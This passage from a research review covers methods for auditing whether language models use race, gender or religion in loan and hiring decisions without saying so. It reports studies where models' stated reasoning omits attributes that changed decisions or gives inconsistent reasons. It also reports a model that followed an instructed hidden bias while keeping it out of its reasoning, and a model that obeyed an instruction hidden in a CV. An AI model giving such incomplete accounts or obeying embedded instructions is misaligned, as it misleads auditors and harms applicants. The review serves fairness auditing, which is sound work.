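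Nakamura also reports 30 cases in which GPT-4o cited a premise but reached the same conclusion after the change, and calls them misrepresentations. These cases do not show that the model ignored the premise. If "bonkus" becomes "zqbonkus" everywhere, the premises become "Stella is a zqbonkus" and "zqbonkuses are bunkuses", and it still follows that Stella is a bunkus. A model that used both premises would therefore reach the same conclusion. Nakamura documents this limitation. A second version of the test, which changes the word in only one premise, detected the dependence in the Stella example.

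These puzzles may also make models look more dependent on their written steps than they usually are. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested one class of steps by replacing their text with text of the same length from an unrelated trace. Across 1,733 cases, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance, while the same replacement elsewhere in a trace did reduce accuracy. The only benchmark that differed was PrOntoQA, the source of Nakamura's puzzles, where accuracy fell by 8.8 points. The paper suggests that PrOntoQA's steps depend unusually closely on one another. In the other benchmarks, a checker that followed the declared flow through a step of the tested class could be following a dependency that the model did not need to reach its answer.

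## Do models leave out protected attributes that change their decisions?

Models often leave out protected attributes that change their decisions. In several experiments, changing an applicant's name, pronouns or religion altered language models' decisions, but their reasoning rarely or never mentioned these details. Nearly all of this evidence comes from reasoning written in free prose, not from traces with declared inputs.

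Comparing what a model declares with what it relies on can give four results:

| | The attribute changes the decision | The attribute does not change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The model declares it | Accurate declaration | False alarm |
| The model does not declare it | Omission | Accurate silence |

In prose, a model "declares" an attribute by verbalising it, that is, citing it as a ground for the decision. An omission is worse for the bank's auditor than a false alarm, because the trace doesn't cite the applicant's gender even though gender changed the result. A false alarm only leads to an unnecessary investigation.

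On one test question about a drug-related stereotype, *Walk the Talk?* (2025) found that GPT-4o's answer depended heavily on the people's genders and social identities, but its explanations never cited either. On the same question, Claude's explanations often cited identity as a reason for declining to guess, yet Claude declined just as consistently when the question gave no information about identity.

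### Counting flipped decisions

An auditor can read which features a model declares but needs an experiment to find out which ones it relies on. Researchers usually run the model on counterfactual pairs and count how often the decision changes.

Suppose the bank's auditor prepares 2,500 loan applications, each in a man's version and a woman's version. In 2,445 pairs, both versions get the same decision. In 40 pairs only the woman gets the loan, and in 15 only the man does. Random sampling will flip some decisions, but chance favours neither gender and would split the 55 flips about evenly, with 27 or 28 in each direction. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split departs from an even one:

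(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 625 / 55 = 11.4

If gender had no effect, a value this large would occur less than 0.1% of the time (p is about 0.0007). But the effect is small. The model approves 25 more women than men out of 2,500, a difference of one percentage point.

The test detects only a net advantage for one side. A model that favoured women in some occupations and men in others would violate noninterference, but if there were 40 flips in each direction, the test would find no net advantage. Auditors who test many attributes also need to correct for the number of tests. For 100 attributes, the common Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% significance threshold by 100, to 0.05%, so the result above, at 0.07%, would no longer be significant.

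### The same CV under different names

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to offer candidates an interview, using 111 real CVs from people in information technology. They varied the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles.

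With simple prompts, the instructions seemed to work, and racial gaps in interview rates stayed at around 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, text from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps rose to as much as 12 points. Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included text from Meta's careers page.

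Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. If a model is prohibited from using race or gender, using either one violates noninterference, whichever group benefits.

When Karvonen and Marks asked the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, the racial gap in the Meta set-up disappeared. The gap came back when they also told the models to be highly selective. They searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no justification that mentioned race or gender.

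One or two sentences leave little room for a full account, so the test of Claude 4 Sonnet, which used its longer, trained reasoning, is more informative. Claude chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 CVs, the decision changed when the demographic signal did, and none of the reasoning acknowledged race or gender. Some of these changes may have been due to chance, but chance would not explain the consistent advantage for Black and female candidates.

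In one pair, "Tamika Williams" and "Todd Baker" had the same career in military IT. Both traces listed the government background and the CV's format as concerns. The model answered yes for Williams, reasoning that the core skills would transfer, but gave the same concerns more weight for Baker and answered no. In the bank's trace, this kind of difference would arise inside `weigh`, and neither version would need to list gender as an input.

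Karvonen and Marks also tested a proxy for race by adding one line about membership in a college's alumni network to anonymised CVs. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, signalled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a white one. Open models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges. Karvonen and Marks write in their abstract that the reasoning does not reveal this bias either, but the checks they describe seem to have used names, so the evidence that reasoning omits the bias is weaker for colleges.

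A college can also signal prestige or region. Their best evidence that the models were responding to race comes from an experiment on the models' internal calculations. At each layer of its calculation, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers. Using a separate set of artificial examples, Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists over texts about Black people and over texts about white people. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction associated with race, and they found one for gender in the same way. While a model processed a CV, they then changed each list v as follows:

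v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here u is the direction scaled to length 1, v·u is the position of v along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If texts about white people average 3 along the race direction and texts about Black people average 1, the edit moves every token to 2 along that direction and changes nothing at right angles to it.

This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also reduced the gaps caused by colleges, which strongly suggests that the models had inferred race from the colleges. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell only slightly, by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

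But the edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted. In the realistic setting, Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 54% to 67%. Raising the less favoured half of the candidates to close a 12-point gap would add only 6 points to the overall rate, so the edit probably affected more than the treatment of race and gender. The edit also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which outside auditors of commercial models rarely have.

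### Searching for unmentioned influences

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance which attributes to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search with a pipeline that needs no access to a model's internals:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests attributes that might influence a decision.
2. Another model writes two versions of each application that differ in one attribute. A third checks for other relevant differences, and the pipeline drops attributes that its writers cannot vary cleanly. This removed 42% of the suggestions.
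3. The model under test decides on the original applications. The pipeline drops any attribute that the model cites as a ground in more than 30% of its responses.
4. The model decides on the pairs in growing batches, and the pipeline applies McNemar's test with a correction for the number of attributes.
5. The pipeline checks the reasoning in the flipped pairs and drops any attribute that the model cites in more than 30% of those responses.

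Arcuschin and colleagues call an attribute an unverbalised bias if it has a statistically significant effect on a model's decisions and the model seldom mentions it as a reason. They use "bias" for any systematic influence, whether or not it is unfair.

They tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. These were the unverbalised biases in the loan task:

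| Version that the models favoured | Models | Increase in approval rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Applicant from a racial or ethnic minority | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Applicant from a minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |
| Applicant with fluent English | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 |
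| Application in a formal tone | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B | 3.3 to 4.4 |

The average effect across all three tasks was 3.4 points. As in the earlier hiring study, the demographic effects favoured women and minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but they did not test this.

About a third of the effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, but these intervals are too wide because Arcuschin and colleagues calculated them with a method for independent samples, which ignores the pairing. McNemar's test uses the pairing, so it is the better guide here. Arcuschin and colleagues also suggest that the effects are lower bounds, which is less convincing because reporting only effects that pass a strict threshold tends to exaggerate their size.

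One of their examples closely resembles the bank's case. Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. Both responses discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, but one treated it as an insurmountable problem and the other found that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. Neither cited religion. In the bank's format, both traces would contain the same `ratio` step with the same correct result, so the auditor would find no error by recalculating it.

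In another pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described the janitor as Caucasian, Claude found the income implausible for the job and raised the possibility of fraud. When the application described the janitor as African American, Claude called the same figure a "strong income level" and approved the loan.

An attribute can count as "unverbalised" even if the model sometimes cites it. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of its responses in the flipped pairs. An auditor with many files might therefore notice the problem, but most affected applicants' traces would give no sign of it. The exact threshold for "unverbalised" matters little, since only about 8% of attributes had citation rates between 20% and 40% in the flipped pairs. How citations are identified matters more. The model used to identify them agreed with human annotators on 84 of 100 samples, and it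 more often marked a citation where people saw none than missed one they saw.

To validate the pipeline, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B. They told the model to approve or reject loans based on one of 20 attributes, in either direction, and to either hide the rule or state it. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly set aside all 40 stated ones. It missed the other six because it counted related words in the reasoning as citations of the attribute. The planted rules were absolute, so the test is little evidence of how well the pipeline detects effects of 2 or 3 points. It does show that a model can follow a forbidden rule and mostly keep it out of its reasoning when told to.

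### Mentioning an attribute and relying on it

Grok 4.1 Fast had fewer unverbalised biases than most of the other models, and none in university admissions. It also mentioned demographics far more often. The pipeline counted one race-related attribute as cited in 67.5% of Grok's ordinary admissions responses, versus 6.0% for GPT-4.1 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Grok sometimes used race as an argument, writing that an applicant "adds diversity value". In loan decisions, it sometimes noted the applicant's demographics and called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting".

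Grok's short list of biases is poor evidence that it ignored race. Arcuschin and colleagues count an attribute as verbalised even when the model dismisses it, which they acknowledge is a weakness of their filter. Their pipeline drops frequently cited attributes before measuring their effect, and it dropped race for Grok. The results therefore don't show whether race changed Grok's admissions decisions. Similarly, if a model called gender irrelevant but was still influenced by it, the list could omit that bias.

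A declared trace can have the same fault. The bank's model might write `note_gender(gender)`, return "irrelevant", and never pass that output to a later step. No declared path would lead from gender to the decision, so the trace would look clean whether or not gender affected the decision.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, handle dismissals better. When a cue has changed the model's answer, they classify the trace as "relied", "discarded" or "unmentioned", and count only "relied" as faithful. This line of research goes back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues put biasing cues into questions and checked whether the reasoning mentioned them. Balasubramanian and colleagues likewise worked mostly with hints and the order of the answer options, not protected attributes.

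Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning acknowledged relying on explicit cues, such as a written hint, more often than other models did, but they seldom acknowledged subtle cues, such as the order of the options. This training may not make models any more likely to acknowledge using protected attributes. On the loan task, Arcuschin and colleagues found three unverbalised biases in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and three in a conventionally trained model built on the same base.

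Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models acknowledge a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. A result from Arcuschin and colleagues fits this idea. In loan decisions, the models that favoured fluent English rarely said so. In hiring, where language skills are an ordinary criterion, the same attribute raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and models cited it as a reason in 79% of responses. If the explanation is right, models will be least open about the attributes that a rule forbids. It remains a conjecture, because nobody has varied how acceptable an attribute seems while holding its effect constant.

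Checking a model's reasoning for prejudice can't reliably replace counting how often its decision flips when a protected attribute changes. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) scored the reasoning and answers of five models on questions about social stereotypes. In most cases, the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was below 0.6. The reasoning still affected the answers, since adding unbiased reasoning to the prompt made all five models' answers less biased.

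### How the influence passes through the text

An attribute that never appears in a trace can still shape what the model writes there. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Thought Branches*, using a small model, Qwen3-8B, and hiring prompts from Karvonen and Marks. They picked eight prompts on which the model's decisions varied and generated 500 traces for each version of the candidate. After replacing names and pronouns with neutral words, they grouped similar sentences and measured how each group changed the chance of an interview. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified, for example, made rejection more likely.

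Such sentences appeared at different rates in the traces for Black women and white men. On average, whether the sentence groups were present accounted for 77.5% of the effect of race and gender on the decision. That figure comes from one model and eight prompts, and the result was statistically significant for only five of the prompts. The figure may also be too high, because a sentence that only states the decision would count toward it.

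If the figure is roughly right, most of the influence passed through the written text. This would happen if gender changed which facts `summarise_history` picked out. An auditor might then find the pattern by comparing hundreds of traces.

Macar and colleagues also showed that such an influence can persist after its source is removed. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, and selected traces in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then put the opening part of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they included more of the trace, and the rise was usually gradual. By analogy, if the bank hid the gender entry halfway through a trace, the earlier steps might already carry its influence.

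### Evidence closer to declared inputs

No published study appears to have tested whether models leave protected attributes out of traces with declared inputs and outputs. The closest study, *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), had four small open models make mortgage decisions and choose their reasons from a fixed list.

They took 8,373 real American mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. For each, they made a second version that kept the applicant's finances the same but changed the neighbourhood to a mostly white one in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. A model that denied an application had to select from nine official reason codes, such as "collateral" or "credit history". None of the codes refers to race or neighbourhood, so a model influenced by either had no specific way to declare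 it.

Three of the four models denied the original applications significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the versions with a white neighbourhood. Unlike in the hiring studies, minorities were at a disadvantage here, so the direction of bias in one setting does not predict the direction in another.

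The stated reasons changed as well. When Llama denied both versions of an application in that New York group, it cited collateral for 39.7% of the originals and 25.4% of the other versions, although both had the same ratio of loan to property value. A Llama model trained on financial text cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in 7 of 15 comparisons, even though the applications contained no credit history.

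A checker that matches declared inputs to the form would catch the second error, because the form has no such field. It would miss the first, because the form contains the loan-to-value ratio and the model could truthfully list it as an input. In that error, the model judged the same ratio differently.

A model's stated reasons can also differ when its decisions barely do. Mistral 7B denied the two versions at nearly the same rate. But among the New York applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods that it denied in both versions, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the counterparts. That reason gives applicants little to correct or dispute.

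Telling the models to disregard the neighbourhood cut Llama 3.1's average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6 but slightly widened Qwen's. Llama also began to cite credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods than for others.

The applications lacked credit scores and other facts that lenders normally use, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The neighbourhood's relative income also changed slightly between versions, so race may not explain the whole gap. And a neighbourhood's racial make-up is only a proxy for the applicant's race.

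Two other works use declarations differently. *BiasCause* (2025) has a model write a causal graph along with its answer, such as one leading from "no credit history" to a low expectation of repayment to a rejected loan. It then looks for sensitive attributes in the graph, so it examines only the declaration. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes an exercise in which the auditor reads an AI agent's trace to find the gender the agent inferred, then compares adverse decisions between the inferred genders at equal levels of risk. The exercise uses artificial data and works only if the agent writes its inference down.

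### Would the bank's format prevent omissions?

The bank's format probably wouldn't prevent omissions. The model still has the whole form in its input when it writes each declared step, and steps such as `weigh` require the same kind of judgement that varied with race and gender in the prose studies. The effect sizes are less likely to carry over from those studies. Asking for a short explanation eliminated one of the gaps in the hiring study, so a stricter format could also change how much an attribute matters.

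The format might reduce omissions because a declared step is supposed to list everything it used, including minor influences that a writer of prose could leave out for brevity. Cohen and Cohen's tests give this some support, since most language steps showed no sign of undeclared inputs, but none of those steps involved a protected attribute.

Training could also make declarations more accurate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained two OpenAI models to make choices according to randomly chosen weights for different attributes, without ever stating the weights. The models' later reports of those weights correlated with the actual ones at about 0.5, and at about 0.75 after training on examples of accurate reports. The original study, *Self-Interpretability* (2025), found that training on accurate reports also improved reports about weights the models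 already had, raising the correlation for GPT-4o from 0.46 to 0.71.

Even a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation in the weights unexplained, so the reports are too imprecise to rule out a small effect of gender. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that the reports might also come from stored facts about the model's preferences rather than from observing the decision as the model makes it. A model could then describe its usual weights correctly and still miss what influenced it in a particular case.

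A fairly simple direct test would be to give counterfactual pairs to a model that declares its inputs, count the flips in each direction, and record how many flipped pairs contain a declared path from the attribute to the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of the pairs flip, 1,600 pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3.1 percentage points between the two directions at the 5% significance level.

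## Can tests and internal measurements show that an attribute was not used?

No test or measurement published so far can prove that a language model ignored a protected attribute. A test can prove that the model used the attribute if changing it repeatably changes even one decision. If an auditor changes the gender on thousands of applications and no decision changes, the result limits how often gender can matter in similar applications. Measurements inside the model can link a decision to parts of the form or of the calculation, but a measured influence of zero can be misleading.

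### What can an outsider prove?

Tschantz and colleagues studied how websites use what they know about visitors to choose advertisements. Someone outside Google can set up a browser, visit certain pages and record the ads that follow, but cannot read Google's code or return the system to an earlier state. The researchers call this kind of audit experimenting. In monitoring, the auditor only watches, while in testing the auditor controls the system completely and can restart it from the same state before every run.

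The bank's auditor might monitor by reading saved traces, but Tschantz and colleagues cite earlier proofs that no monitor can detect information flow. The auditor might also experiment by sending invented applications to the bank's live website, or test by running a private copy of the model.

An auditor tests for a causal effect by setting the gender, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the probabilities of the decisions change. Theorem 3 in Tschantz and colleagues is the equivalence mentioned earlier, that a system violates noninterference exactly when such an effect exists. To prove it, they describe the system as a machine in which each new state depends on the previous state and the latest input, and each output depends on the state. They then write the same rules as a causal model, with an equation for every state and output at every moment. Once the experimenter sets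 all the inputs, the equations that would normally produce them no longer apply, which leaves a product of the machine's probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The machine and the causal model therefore give every output the same probability, so any difference between two genders in one also appears in the other.

The theorem requires all other inputs to stay fixed, but an outsider cannot see them all. For example, Google's ads also depend on what advertisers do. Tschantz and colleagues address this by treating Google and its advertisers as one system. But an experiment may then find an effect without showing who caused it, since Google might have passed the visitor's data to an advertiser who reacted to it. The bank's auditor could face the same uncertainty if the bank sends each application to an outside fraud-screening company and adds the company's score to the model's prompt.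 An experiment on the live website might then detect the company's use of gender instead of the model's.

An outsider who sees every input and output still cannot be certain that a system used an attribute. Suppose an auditor submits a man's application, which the bank approves, and then an identical one from a woman, which it denies. The auditor concludes that gender mattered. But a system that always approves the first application and denies the second, regardless of who applies, would have produced the same record. Tschantz and colleagues prove this generally. For any record that leads an audit to report interference, meaning that the attribute affected the outputs, they construct a system that replays the recorded outputs and ignores its inputs. This system has no interference, but the audit must still report it because the record is the same. So any audit based only on inputs and outputs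 that ever reports interference will be wrong about some systems (Theorem 1).

The proof for reports of noninterference is similar. Suppose the bank approves both applications, and the auditor concludes that the bank ignores gender. Another system could give the same two answers but deny the first application if it came from a woman. The auditor cannot tell the two systems apart, having never tried that input. Theorem 2 therefore covers any audit that ever reports noninterference, as long as the secret can take at least two values and the system can give at least two outputs. Both theorems hold even for systems with no randomness.

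The theorems rule out certainty, but tests can still provide strong evidence. Tschantz and colleagues recommend assigning the attribute at random to many cases and applying a permutation test. Suppose the auditor sends the live website 20 applications with equivalent finances, randomly labelling ten as men's and ten as women's, and the bank approves nine of the men's and three of the women's. If gender had no effect, the bank would have approved the same 12 applications under any labelling. Only about 1% of the possible labellings would give men nine or more of the 12 approvals, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This method detects interference. Tschantz and colleagues left detecting noninterference to future work.

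### Rerunning a fixed model

A copy of the bank's model is easier to audit than Google's ads because the auditor can clear any memory of earlier applications, fix the random draws and restart the model in the same state for each form. Restarting also removes the problem posed by the replaying system from the proof of Theorem 1, which would return to the beginning of its recording and give both forms the same answer. If the man's form leads to "approve" and the woman's to "deny" on every restart, that one pair is enough to show that the model has violated noninterference.

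The auditor does need to use the same model in both runs, but a provider that hosts the model might update it in between. If the auditor cannot control the random draws, they again have to compare approval rates over many runs.

Restarting the system does not let the auditor prove that an attribute was not used, because the system may still react differently to an input that the auditor never tried, as in the proof of Theorem 2. To rule this out by testing alone, the auditor would have to try every possible form with every gender. If income and debt payments could each take 10,000 values, those two fields alone would have 100 million combinations, and the free-text employment history would add many more. The analysis of the German tax program avoided testing every input by working from the code.

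### What do 3,000 pairs without a flip show?

Instead of a proof, the auditor can get a statistical bound. Let r be the share of applications for which a change of gender would flip the decision. If the auditor draws n applications independently from the bank's applicants, the probability of finding no flips is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5%:

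(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

For 3,000 pairs, the bound is 0.1%. If gender flipped more than one decision in 1,000, the auditor would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no flips.

This is a strong result, but at a bank with 200,000 applications a year, up to 200 decisions could still depend on gender. Lowering that limit to 20 would require 30,000 pairs without a flip.

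The bound also applies only to the population the auditor sampled. Suppose 1% of applicants have taken a long career break. A sample of 3,000 would include about 30 of them, and 30 pairs without a flip only limit the rate in this group to 9.5%. If changing gender flipped 5% of their decisions and no others, the whole sample would still contain no flips about a fifth of the time. An auditor worried about career breaks should therefore sample many more of these applicants.

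The pairs also need to be independent. If the auditor takes 30 real applications and has a language model write 100 variations of each, the 3,000 pairs may contain little more information than 30 independent pairs. The bound does not carry over to a new version of the model or a new prompt. In the hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, large racial gaps appeared only after the researchers added realistic details to the prompt.

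A model that samples its answers will produce some flips by chance, so the auditor will rarely see zero flips and will have to use McNemar's test instead.

### Measuring the response to small changes

Tests on pairs use only the model's inputs and outputs. An auditor who has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, can also measure how the output responds to one part of the input. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), short for Geometric Information Flow, does this for a span, which is any continuous stretch of the prompt, such as the gender entry.

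A model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. In principle, GIF adds small random noise to the embeddings of the span, leaves the rest of the prompt alone, and measures how far the probabilities of the next token move. If they barely move, someone who saw only the output could learn almost nothing about the noise. If they move a lot, the output reveals more. The exact amount is the mutual information between the noise U and the output Y:

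I(U; Y) = average over U of KL(p_U, p_avg).

Here p_U is the next-token distribution under a particular noise, p_avg is the average of these distributions, and KL again measures the distance between p_U and p_avg.

Averaging over all possible noise would take too long, so Štorek and colleagues derive a bound:

I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(I + τM) + an error that shrinks faster than τ, where M = JᵀWᵀFWJ.

τ sets the size of the noise, and the I inside the determinant is the identity matrix. J describes how the model's last internal state responds to a small change in the span, W converts that state into a score for each possible token, and F describes how the probabilities respond to the scores. The determinant, det, combines the sensitivity in all directions into one number. The computer-checked proof assumes that the model behaves almost linearly very close to the original prompt.

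In a hiring example, the instructions require five years of experience with Python and machine learning. The candidate has two years of JavaScript, but the CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the model follows it. Štorek and colleagues estimate a flow of 82 bits from the hidden instruction into the recommendation, 27 from the hiring criteria and 16 from the neutral text. These figures depend on the chosen size of the noise, so their ranking is more informative than the number of bits.

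In another of their examples, a model turns private notes into a public comment that includes a neighbour's name but not the neighbour's address, and GIF assigns the address a flow of zero. This result is useful for finding text that did not leak, but it would be weaker evidence that the bank's model ignored gender, because the bound is local and covers only very small changes to the embedding. Replacing "woman" with "man" is a jump from one embedding to another, so the model might be insensitive to small changes around "woman" and still decide differently when the entry is "man".

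The measure also shrinks when the model is confident. For a choice between "approve" and "deny", F contributes a factor of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of approval. This factor is 0.25 at p = 50% and 0.0099 at p = 99%. The same shift in the model's scores therefore counts about 25 times less at 99% than at 50%, even if gender is the reason the model is so confident.

### Following the model's attention

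*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the structure of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each token position and performs most of its operations on one position at a time. Information moves between positions only through attention. A model has many attention heads. For every position, each head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then collects information from them in proportion to the weights.

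Xu and colleagues prove that a small change at position s can alter what a head collects for a later position t by at most

a(t, s) × c(t, s),

where a(t, s) is the attention weight and c(t, s) depends on the model's numbers at those positions. The token at s can affect the head in two ways, by supplying information and by changing the weights, and both effects are proportional to a(t, s). Following the bound through all the layers shows that if no chain of attention leads from a span to the output, a small change in the span has no effect there. The proof does not cover hybrid models, which also move information through other kinds of layer.

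In a real model, this result alone can almost never show that an attribute was not used, because every part of the prompt receives at least a little attention. Heavy attention doesn't prove use either. An attention head may put nearly all its weight on the gender entry but add nothing to the model's calculation, or another head may cancel its contribution.

A low attention weight can be just as misleading. Xu and colleagues construct a head that gives an input a weight of about two billionths when it has one value, but gives it almost all the weight when it has another, which switches the answer. At the bank, such a head would attend to the gender entry only if it contained "man". The entry in a woman's application would receive almost no attention, although the bank's decision would have been different if the entry had been "man". Xu and colleagues compare this to an implicit flow through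 a skipped branch in a program. The example is artificial, and in their data from Qwen3-8B, each input that had reached the output received a weight of 1% or more from at least 11 heads.

Xu and colleagues also prove that measures of sensitivity fail on confident answers. If p is the probability of the answer the model gave, the sensitivity of log p to small changes in the input is at most proportional to 1 − p. In one of their constructions, this sensitivity is about 0.00000004, yet reversing the sign of the input reverses the answer. Qwen3-8B gave its chosen token more than 99% of the probability in one in five outputs. On the most confident fifth of outputs, GIF ranked an input that had reached the output above one that hadn't in 63% to 75% of cases, compared with 91% to 96% for Sightline. The GIF figures come from the stronger of two versions in Xu and colleagues' own implementation.

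Removing a span and checking whether the output changes avoids this problem, but it can miss information that appears twice in the prompt, because removing either copy may change nothing even though removing both would. Xu and colleagues tested this by adding two extra copies of a value to prompts. The share of cases in which removal ranked the original value above an unrelated one fell from at least 93% to between 54% and 69%, where 50% is chance. Sightline's figure was at least 99%.

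### Sightline's miss rate

Neither strong nor weak attention shows whether an input was used, so Sightline learns from examples to distinguish used inputs from unused ones. It runs the model once over a recorded prompt and output and measures the attention from each head to each placeholder, a slot that a program fills with a value such as a name. A simple statistical model then converts these measurements into a score.

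To limit missed flows, Xu and colleagues took about 1,000 groups of related software projects, and from each group they drew one placeholder that had reached the output. They ranked the placeholders' scores and set the cut-off at the tenth lowest. A new case from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that its score falls below the cut-off is at most 10/1,001, or just under 1%.

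In tests on four models, Sightline missed about 1% of the inputs that had reached the output and correctly cleared 44% to 66% of those that had not. With the same permitted miss rate, the best competing method for each model cleared 22% to 38%. Sightline also found all 476 flows in which a model had copied a planted value into its output. The smallest of the four sets had 100 flows, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3% on the miss rate for such copying.

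The 1% figure would be a poor guide to the bank's use of gender. Three language models supplied the labels for training and calibration by comparing each prompt with its output. This comparison can easily miss the influence of gender, as with the earlier summary "stable", so Sightline would probably learn to miss it too.

The guarantee is also an average over many programs, while the bank has one loan prompt, for which the miss rate could be much higher. The miss rate also varies across outputs. When Xu and colleagues allowed Sightline to miss 5% of flows overall on one model, it missed 10% on the most confident fifth of outputs. The models in these tests had their reasoning mode switched off, so the results don't show how well Sightline would work on long reasoning traces.

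### When several details signal gender

An application can reveal gender through the gender entry, the name, the pronouns and the employment history. These overlapping details can defeat a removal test just as exact copies can. If the model can infer gender from any of the others, changing only the gender entry may never flip a decision. The auditor could then put a low upper bound on the effect of the entry but would still know almost nothing about the effect of gender.

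A better test should change the entry, the name and the pronouns together, and use several names for each gender. Among confident outputs, Xu and colleagues found 84 cases in which one alternative value left the output unchanged but another changed it. The history is harder to change. The auditor could replace "maternity leave" with "paternity leave" of the same length, but cannot remove a career break without also changing a fact that the bank may consider.

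Measuring flow from a span does not show what the model used the span for. For example, `summarise_history` has to read the history, so both GIF and Sightline should report a flow from it whether the model used the history to judge the applicant's reliability or to infer the applicant's gender.

### Editing what the model infers

To separate these uses, researchers look for the part of the model's internal state that represents the attribute, regardless of which words it came from. They then change that part and see whether the decision changes. Karvonen and Marks used such an edit to shrink racial and gender gaps in hiring. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested more directly whether the part it identified behaves like race.

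Nguyen and Tan gave two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, invented applications for university places and jobs. Each listed the applicant's qualifications and a name that suggested their race. Gemma's admission rate was 15 percentage points higher for white applicants than for Black ones. When Nguyen and Tan told Gemma not to discriminate, their measure of bias rose by 45% in admissions and more than doubled in hiring. Other instructions made Gemma reject everyone, which removes every racial gap and would also satisfy noninterference, but makes the model useless.

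They then searched for a subspace, meaning a set of directions in the model's internal state, that represented race. The search worked as follows:

1. Take two applications, a target and a source with a different name.
2. Record what the model decides about the target's qualifications with the source's name.
3. Run the target's original application, but replace the part of its internal state that lies in the subspace with the source's part.
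4. Adjust the subspace until the edit in step 3 gives the decision from step 2 as often as possible.

In symbols, the edit replaces the target's state H(t) with

H′ = P⊥H(t) + P H(s),

where P keeps the part inside the subspace, P⊥ keeps the rest, and s is the source. On new applications, the edit gave the same decision as changing the name 74% to 85% of the time. This is causal evidence that the subspace carries information from the name into the decision.

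Next, for each applicant, Nguyen and Tan replaced the part of the model's internal state that lay in the subspace with its average over a group of applicants, so that it no longer differed between races. This cut Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%, and Llama's bias in admissions by 32%. Much of the bias remained, either because race also affected the decision outside the subspace or because averaging did not fully remove the information about race. The subspace was large, covering 500 of the 2,048 dimensions in Gemma's internal state. Since the names differed in gender as well as race, it may have captured both.

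The edit did not transfer reliably. Editing a subspace found in admissions also reduced bias in hiring, but it could fail when the researchers rearranged the admissions prompt or stated the applicant's race. An auditor who finds a gender subspace with one loan form therefore can't assume it works for another. If an edit changes no decisions, gender may still affect them through a part of the state that the edit didn't change.

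*It's How You Ask* (2026) used a similar technique, activation patching, to study writing styles associated with women and men. The researchers took two versions of a prompt that differed in style and copied the internal state at one layer from one version into the other. The output changed most when they copied layers 0 to 7. This is partly expected, because copying the state near the start of the calculation is close to replacing the prompt. The experiment is still relevant to the bank, since the style of a personal statement on a loan form could signal gender even if the statement contains no gendered words.

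### What can probes add?

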